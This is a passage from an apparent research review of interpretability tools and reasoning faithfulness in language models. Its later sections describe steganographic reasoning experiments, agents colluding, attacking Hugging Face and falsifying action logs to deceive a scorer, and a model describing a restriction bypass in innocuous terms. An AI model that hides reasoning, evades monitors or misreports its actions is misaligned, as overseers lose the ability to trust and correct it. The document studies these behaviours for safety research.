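Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what experimental results this procedure and its alternatives would each produce, then compared those predictions with results from small fine-tuned models, mostly Pythia-160M. In the main test, they changed the first shuffle in a list, ran the model on the changed list, and restored the original list's activations in one layer up to some position. If the model combines shuffles in groups, the stretch they have to restore should grow exponentially with depth, and it did. Probes for the current order also became accurate at a roughly exponential rate. No model showed the pattern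 expected from updating the order one step at a time.

Any shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps between two objects. Some models first worked out whether the total so far was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used grouping to settle the rest. The odd-or-even part stayed correct on longer lists than the full answer did. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and earlier training, but sometimes only on the order of the training examples. Two copies of a model could therefore reach the same correct states by different methods, and a reader couldn't tell which method each used from its answers on lists of familiar length.

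The researchers warn that their tests can rule out a procedure but can't prove that a model follows one exactly, and that models may handle situations described in ordinary language differently. One reason to expect a difference comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which separates problems in which each update simply sets a value from harder ones in which the result depends on the previous value. Shuffles are the harder kind, whereas "grab letter" simply puts the letter in the agent's hand, wherever it was before. A model could therefore find the letter by looking up the last action that mentioned it.

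These models also never receive their own answers as input, whereas an agent that writes its state every turn can update it one step at a time, because the previous state is in the text. The state words would pass the match test whether or not the model worked step by step, since each order became readable in the activations by the later layers. The "then" between them might mislead, though, if the model never used one state to compute the next.

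### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, a group at Anthropic published a tool that lists the words a model is poised to say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change to an activation shifts the probabilities of the words that follow. They measured these effects on 1,000 ordinary passages and averaged them:

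J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and position, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix (a *Jacobian*) that describes how a small change in each number of *h* changes each number of h_final. A derivative from a single passage would partly reflect what the model was doing with an idea in that passage. The average, *J*, keeps the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word, now or later. Multiplying a new activation by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

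Nobody has to choose the labels, but they are limited to the vocabulary, which is a very long fixed list. Each token has its own direction in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually up to about 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

They used the lens to look for steps that a model takes without writing them down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps changed the answer to the one that fit the new word 70%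 of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might have included a little of "8", in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. The animal swaps took effect earlier in the network than the answer swaps, by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to have used the animal to find the answer.

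The lens also showed planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it gave "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of planning than the changed last word alone, because just making the model more likely to say "light" wouldn't produce a suitable word before it.

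The experiment closest to an agent's decision involved two options, A and B. The prompt told the model that it had just chosen A and whether the result had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping them reversed the choice in both. If the model had first written "switch to B", that plan label would have matched a feature that helped cause the action. This demonstration used only one pair of prompts, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

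A model's silent steps can also be unrelated to the text it is writing. When the researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". A reader couldn't have learned everything the model was doing from the sentence it was writing.

### What still worked without these words

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop it from producing output. Sonnet 4.5 still judged sentiment and grammar, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions like the spider one fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of the removal. It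 also got much worse at summaries, analogies, translation and writing sonnets.

When researchers intervened inside the model, rather than editing its text, its performance on school maths problems fell far less if it wrote out its working than if it had to answer directly. Their explanation is that writing the steps down saves the model from having to hold them internally. This fits the argument that reasoning text can serve as working memory.

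Two smaller experiments distinguish match from use unusually well. One used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped, for example, "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The other used eleven passages with fixed-width lines and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Is the word in the lens? | Does swapping it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
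| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Almost never |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Almost never |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text and break the line in the right place | No | No |

After the swap, the model would say that a Spanish passage was in French and then continue it in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable in both cases but affected only the model's answer about the language. A probe for the passage's language would presumably have succeeded in both cases without revealing this difference. The line breaks are the opposite case, because the model must have tracked the length to break the lines correctly, yet no number appeared in the lens until a question called for one.

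We can't infer from this which of an agent's choices depend on words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models use the J-space when they have to pass a result to some unusual next step, and bypass it for routine work, but they say they can't predict which tasks will count as routine. Picking up the nearest object might or might not be routine for an agent, and that could change after 10,000 training puzzles.

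Anthropic invited outside comments on the work, including *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. They helped develop the theory that inspired the work, according to which people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They call the result a landmark and see close parallels with the brain. They also point out that people often invent explanations for what they did, and they suspect that the J-space has the same weakness. They give the addition case as an example but say the evidence for this weakness isn't yet sufficient.

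A word in the lens is one the model is ready to output, and a model can be ready to output something false about itself. Only the swaps show that a word also affected the model's computation.

Dehaene and Naccache thought 25 simultaneous concepts was suspiciously many, given that people manage three or four, and their questions led to further experiments. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Another test used a passage that hinted at France without naming it. Removing "France" from the earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but when the model was told not to name it, the removal made it fail about five times as often. The same word had different effects at different depths, so testing whether the model uses a word at one layer can miss what the word does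 at another. In the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Natural language autoencoders

The lens produces a list of single tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted sentences. Their *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and has to produce a vector ĥ as close to *h* as it can. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. The researchers measure quality by the fraction of variance explained,

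FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

That formula doesn't require the description to be readable. The descriptions use human vocabulary because both models were first trained on summaries of text passages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote these summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This stage alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments that skipped it, some runs began producing garbled text while their scores rose. A high score therefore doesn't show that a description uses words in their usual sense, just as good performance didn't show this for the program that adds ten to its numbers.

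The finished systems showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The descriptions still contain many errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that appeared at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the scores improved. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the score is a poor check on any one sentence. The researchers could count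 these errors by comparing the descriptions with the text. They have nothing comparable for checking claims about what the model was planning, and the error rate for those claims could be quite different.

They therefore tried changing the descriptions. At the end of the carrot line, the verbaliser's text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned rabbits, as the earlier study would suggest. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the next line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Only about half of the attempts worked well, and some produced odd phrases, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The intervention might also have made the word "mouse" more likely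 without changing any plan.

A second edit avoids that problem. A formula in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random push. The edit didn't mention which numbers to produce, so the changed word must have affected the choice through its meaning. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't recur through Anthropic's public interface.

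### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these tools to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. So the auditors looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. To use a supervised probe here, somebody would have had to guess in advance that the user's supposed native language mattered.

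The main finding is that a description of a model's activations can mention suspicion of a test when its written reasoning doesn't. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and testers check whether it blackmails him. Opus 4.6 didn't, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

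To measure this more widely, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description indicated a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

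No one can observe directly whether the model took the situation for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. Pushing the activations towards or away from a pattern for "this is a test" raised or lowered the measure, as expected. Rewriting the prompts to look like real requests lowered it or left it the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The descriptions therefore probably pick up something real, but the percentages are only good for comparisons. Any-of-50 is an arbitrary rule, and on the blackmail test the measure gave a lower figure than the model's own statements did. The descriptions didn't mention being tested even at tokens right next to a written remark about it, so the tool can miss something the model has just put into words.

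None of this shows that the unspoken suspicion affected what Opus 4.6 did. Gurnee and colleagues tested for a causal effect in an older model, Sonnet 4.5, by removing the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" in six versions of the blackmail test. The model's written remarks about being tested fell from 71% of responses to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 to 13. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, since it still refused in the great majority of runs. A transcript that omitted the suspicion would have given an incomplete account of why the model refused.

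### Features that have no words

Tools that describe activations in words will tend to find features that people already have words for. The lens is the more limited of the two tools because it has one direction per token. It shows "prompt injection" as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. The list of tokens also doesn't show how they relate. If "letter", "key" and "nearest" all appeared for the container agent, the lens wouldn't show which object the agent had represented as nearest. The last-item rule has no single-token name, so it might appear as "last", as "letter", or not at all.

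A verbaliser can write "the last item listed here", but it may not, because it learned its style from another model's guesses about what language models attend to, and a plausible remark about letters and baskets could earn nearly the same reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that even a copy of the model may be unable to put some of the model's information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone trained in. The descriptions also depend on the choice of layer. The same researchers trained autoencoders on a model whose secret objective was to please the automated judges used in its training. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle mentioned the objective, while those from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned only particular habits that resulted from it.

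People can sometimes describe a feature even when no word for it appears in the written state or the tool's output. The odd-or-even count is absent from any textual state, but Li, Guo and Andreas could describe it precisely once they knew what to look for. Line length also has an ordinary name, but the lens didn't show it while the model was breaking lines. There is still little evidence for features that people can't describe, partly because these tools are badly suited to finding them.

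The reconstruction error gives some idea of how much a description leaves out. With an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. We can't tell from the FVE whether that remainder includes noise, exact wording, grammar or a feature that determines the next action. Even a small remainder could matter, because the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation but carries most of the silent reasoning that Gurnee and colleagues tested. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct nine tenths of the variation and still miss most of that reasoning.

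Interventions on the remainder are more informative. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the pattern for the unspoken step without using the lens. They then split it into the part that word directions could build, which was only 10–15% of it, and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the much larger second part. Some of that 28% might have come from later layers turning the second part back into words. When the researchers blocked this by holding the word directions at their original values, the rate fell to 6%. For these questions, the words covered nearly everything about the unspoken step that affected the answer. For line breaks, by contrast, changing the numbers in the lens made no difference, so something outside it must have done the counting.

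Nobody has published the same test for an agent's plan, but the container task would suit it. Suppose a verbaliser describes the agent's activation at Basket A as a plan to collect the letter. A researcher could subtract the reconstruction from the activation and replace the remainder with the remainder from a prompt that lists the letter before the creature. If the agent then took the creature, the cause would be something the description left out, most likely the order of the list. If it still took the letter, the result would be weaker evidence, because information about the order could have affected the choice through other tokens or layers.

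## Hidden codes, drifting vocabulary and reports on deployed models

A language model could in principle use sentences as a private code, like the program that adds ten to every number it writes. It could write a sensible plan about letters and baskets while using some other property of the wording to track a different calculation. Someone who monitored the agent by reading its plans would see nothing wrong.

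### Four ways for text to mislead

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes this possibility from three others that are easy to confuse with it.

*Unfaithful reasoning* is readable text that gives reasons other than the model's real ones, as when the container agent explains that the letter is nearest but chose it because it came last in the list. A *hidden message* is information the model already has and conceals in ordinary text, without computing anything in the process. *Openly illegible reasoning* does real work but looks like gibberish, so a reader at least knows that something is unreadable. In *steganographic reasoning*, the model computes in a code that reads as innocent text about something else. (Steganography means hiding the fact that there is a message at all.)

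Steganographic reasoning matters most for the meaning of plan labels because text carrying a hidden code would pass the usual tests of whether it causes the model's actions, even though its ordinary meaning would be false. A label such as "letter" would fail the match test however strongly the action depended on it. The maze models that learned from mismatched traces also wrote text whose ordinary meaning was false, but nobody has shown that their traces carried a code.

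Paraphrasing can help detect such a code, because it keeps the ordinary meaning but scrambles anything the exact wording carried. Karpov (2026) notes in *NEST* that Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden content when they paraphrased their assistant's reasoning, and that a later experiment, which trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning, also found none. Karpov considers both results weak evidence.

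### Attempts to elicit hidden reasoning

To reason steganographically, a model must work out the next step and, at the same time, hide it in text that makes sense. Karpov tested only the second skill, asking 34 models to conceal a given sequence of digits in the answer to an unrelated question. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, hid four-digit sequences without error 54% of the time but never managed sixteen digits. Another model that read the answers rarely noticed anything.

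Only five models took the harder test, in which they also had to solve a hidden problem. For each model, Karpov chose problems that it could solve with open written reasoning but not by answering directly. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was right, the monitor did not flag it, and the same model failed the problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The success rate was zero for most combinations of model and problem type, and never exceeded 11%. Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, some refused, and some hid text but got the problem wrong.

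Claude Opus 4.6 failed 128 problems when it had to hide its reasoning but solved them after writing full stops, and the reverse never happened. Since it could solve them with meaningless text, these problems can't have depended on written reasoning as much as the selection was meant to ensure. The failure at hidden reasoning is still clear, because the model did far worse when it had to hide its reasoning than when it wrote full stops.

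Karpov only prompted the models, and training might bring out an ability that prompting doesn't. Schulz and colleagues therefore compared prompting with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. The hidden problems required tracking something over several steps, much as an agent tracks its state.

| What the model had to do | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
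|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a given message | Several successes | Learned | Learned |
| Reason illegibly in the open | GPT-5.5 succeeded | Learned | Learned fastest |
| Reason behind ordinary text | No successes | Not learned reliably | Learned by some models, with 2.4 to 20 times the training that messages took |
| Reason behind text full of arbitrary choices | GPT-5.5 succeeded | Learned | Learned |

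Some findings looked like steganographic reasoning at first. Models often hid the first few intermediate results correctly and then did no better than chance. They had probably worked out those few results internally before encoding them, so the text contained a hidden message rather than hidden reasoning.

The successes in the last row of the table are more convincing. With a convenient cover task, GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% when it had to answer without written steps (guessing would get 50%). The other eight models that Schulz and colleagues prompted this way failed. The researchers also changed one value in the hidden working of models they had trained. Past the first three or four steps, none of these models recovered the right value. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track. The model that calculated 6% in the television puzzle also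 carried an altered number forward, but it was following the ordinary meaning of its text, while these models were following the hidden meaning.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that the task is difficult because, in a single pass, the model must read its last hidden result, work out the next one, conceal it, and write something sensible about another subject. When the cover text consists of arbitrary choices, it barely has to make sense, so the model has less to do at once. They didn't test this explanation directly. If they are right, agents deserve more suspicion than models writing essays, because an agent's transcript is full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code.

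They report that nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, and they suggest three possible reasons: training may rarely reward it, models may lack enough control over their reasoning text, or the skill may be hard to learn. Their experiments tested the last possibility, so they had the models write the hidden working in their answers, which models can control more easily. But they trained mostly small and medium-sized models, and they prompted the leading ones without training them. In each setting where only some models learned the skill, the more capable models tended to learn it, so the result may not hold as models improve.

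### Recovering the content of illegible reasoning

If a model reasoned in a hidden code, its activations might still reveal what it was reasoning about. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter open model to write its reasoning in a simple cipher and its answers in normal English. They then tried to recover the reasoning without using the cipher.

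They used the *logit lens*, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. It applies the model's final output step directly to an activation from a middle layer, which gives the words that the activation would produce if the remaining layers did nothing. The test questions needed two unwritten facts, such as who the first American woman in space was and which state she came from. While the model was writing a word in cipher, the lens often showed the same word in English. This worked best around layer 58 and much less well at layer 40.

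Fang and Marks joined these words into a rough transcript and had a small language model turn it into readable English. A larger model then compared the result with the true reasoning, which the researchers obtained by decoding the cipher. The reconstructions scored well above unrelated transcripts, and improved further when only words the lens gave with high confidence were kept.

So text can be unreadable while the features behind it remain ordinary English concepts. This is a reason not to treat illegible reasoning as evidence for the strong form of mismatch, since the model may have spelled a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way just before writing it.

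However, the experiment's design made this outcome likely, because the training examples were the original model's English reasoning converted into cipher, and the fine-tuning changed the model only lightly. Fang and Marks acknowledge that this may have left the middle layers largely unchanged, and that a code that arose during reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly. Steganographic text should also be harder to decode than a cipher, because words from the cover story would appear in the lens too, and the reader would have to separate them from those of the hidden message.

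### Words that change their meaning

A word can drift from its usual meaning without anyone designing a code. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that some words in reasoning traces had non-standard meanings. Fang and Marks mention that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar observation about GPT-5, which used the word "marinade" in its reasoning for no clear reason.

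A strange word may have a stable new meaning, in which case it could still pass the match test once someone worked out that meaning. It may also be a habit of style that affects nothing. Counting how often the word appears can't tell these two cases apart. A researcher would have to replace the word and see whether the action changed, or track it across enough transcripts to see what it occurs with.

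METR was able to follow many such words after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

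The agents gave some words their own meanings. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, and they called the scoring program "causal" because they believed it checked *how* an agent had obtained the flag. These meanings had drifted from ordinary usage, but apparently towards concepts that people can follow, since they are easy to explain in English and fit what the agents did. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags, while poisoned agents searched for ways to remove the evidence from their records.

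Other terms were harder to interpret. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a shared project and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent. Such a misreading can look coherent, since a project with hundreds of participants might well have a phase one. The published report also marks phrases in the reasoning that METR couldn't interpret with confidence.

### A false belief that explains the behaviour

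A mistaken belief in the transcripts also helps to show whether the written reasoning was connected to the agents' choices. Within hours of the first messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. METR understands that they could have submitted these flags and received full marks. They didn't, because they believed that a model would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

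The agents instead spent days trying to understand and deceive a scorer that didn't exist in the form they imagined. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Their written reasoning was wrong about how the scoring worked, but it probably reflected what drove them, because their actions make much more sense under the scoring they described than under the real one.

The mistake doesn't show which text led the agents to act as they did, though. They had read a paper about the benchmark and one another's messages about the scorer. An agent might have acted on those directly and only repeated the belief in its reasoning. To separate these causes, someone would have to edit the sentence stating the belief in the agent's reasoning and leave the messages unchanged.

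METR estimates that at least 20% of the agents considered falsifying the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of commands or their results, though as far as METR could find, these were all small tests. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. In one transcript, the record showed a false result while the agent noted in its reasoning that the deception had worked. The reasoning in that case was more accurate than the record of actions, which researchers often use as the standard for judging what a model writes.

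METR isn't sure why the agents didn't alter their reasoning. It suggests that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on reasoning text may have led the models to ignore the possibility that a scorer would read it. That would fit Korbak and colleagues' concern about rewarding models for approved text.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, and its findings about evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

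OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail, including tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. A monitor read Astra's reasoning, its actions or both and answered a question about what Astra had done, and OpenAI checked the answer against a separate record. On average, the monitor did worse with Astra's reasoning than with its predecessor's, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the difference nearly disappeared in several tests but remained in others.

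One of the remaining differences is a clear failure of completeness. On a set of health questions, the testers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's tests of open-weight models, the reasoning mentioned hints far more often than the answers did, so we can't assume that either kind of text always reveals more about what influenced the model.

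The models also used different words for getting around a restriction in a coding task. Astra often described this as ordinary modular programming, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. Astra probably used the words in their usual senses, but left out what a reader most needed to know, which was that it had bypassed a restriction.

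OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning text by asking them to follow instructions about its style or content. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one case, Astra filled its reasoning with an unrelated scene, as instructed, and still answered a trivia question correctly. The model could presumably recall the answer without any written steps, so this isn't steganographic reasoning. But Astra's control over its reasoning text does weaken one of the three reasons that Schulz and colleagues give for the absence of hidden reasoning in production models. If models can now control this text, their explanation depends more on the other two reasons, that hidden reasoning is hard to learn and that training doesn't reward it.

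OpenAI argues that a model which can't reason steganographically can hide only what it can do without written reasoning. The argument is sound if the premise holds, but the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is growing. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. OpenAI found that this ability and the model's control over its reasoning rose together, and is still investigating why.

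Astra's design raises a related concern because, Fortune (2026) reports, it uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once before producing a token. This lets a model take more steps in sequence without writing them down, which loosens the limit that is supposed to force long reasoning into the text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control.

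### Written awareness and internal evidence

The monitorability tests for Astra compare its reasoning with its actions and with measured outcomes, but they don't show whether the reasoning matches its activations. Anthropic tried to check this for Claude Opus 4.6 by looking for suspicions of being tested that the model hadn't written down. OpenAI counted only written suspicions, which appeared in 9.6% of Astra's transcripts and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI employees' past coding tasks. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning, so the true difference could be larger.

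OpenAI also had a monitor judge whether thoughts about being graded or watched had led to the behaviour that followed. According to the system card, this judgement isn't causal, because the monitor only interprets the text. In simulated hacking tasks run by the AI Security Institute, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in every one of a selected group of transcripts, but still often went beyond them. Finding such thoughts in these transcripts therefore wouldn't have shown whether the agent stayed within its limits.

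### Selection and access

Incident reports and records of real coding work can reveal things that a designed puzzle would miss, such as the new sense of "poisoned" or the agents' mistaken idea of the scorer. They are much less useful for estimating how common these things are. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later 1,196 that mentioned the message board, with some overlap. Any percentage from these transcripts describes agents that had already found the board, not OpenAI's agents in general.

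The readings are also hard to check. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and METR couldn't rule out that some summaries were dishonest.

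METR's private version of its report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty and had the right to remove other non-public information. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Apollo Research also had limited access when it tested Astra. It could see Astra's reasoning for two days, but it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

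Testing whether the agents' writing caused their actions or only described them requires access to the model, so more text would not have been enough. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. METR couldn't query it, and OpenAI says its own researchers can't either.
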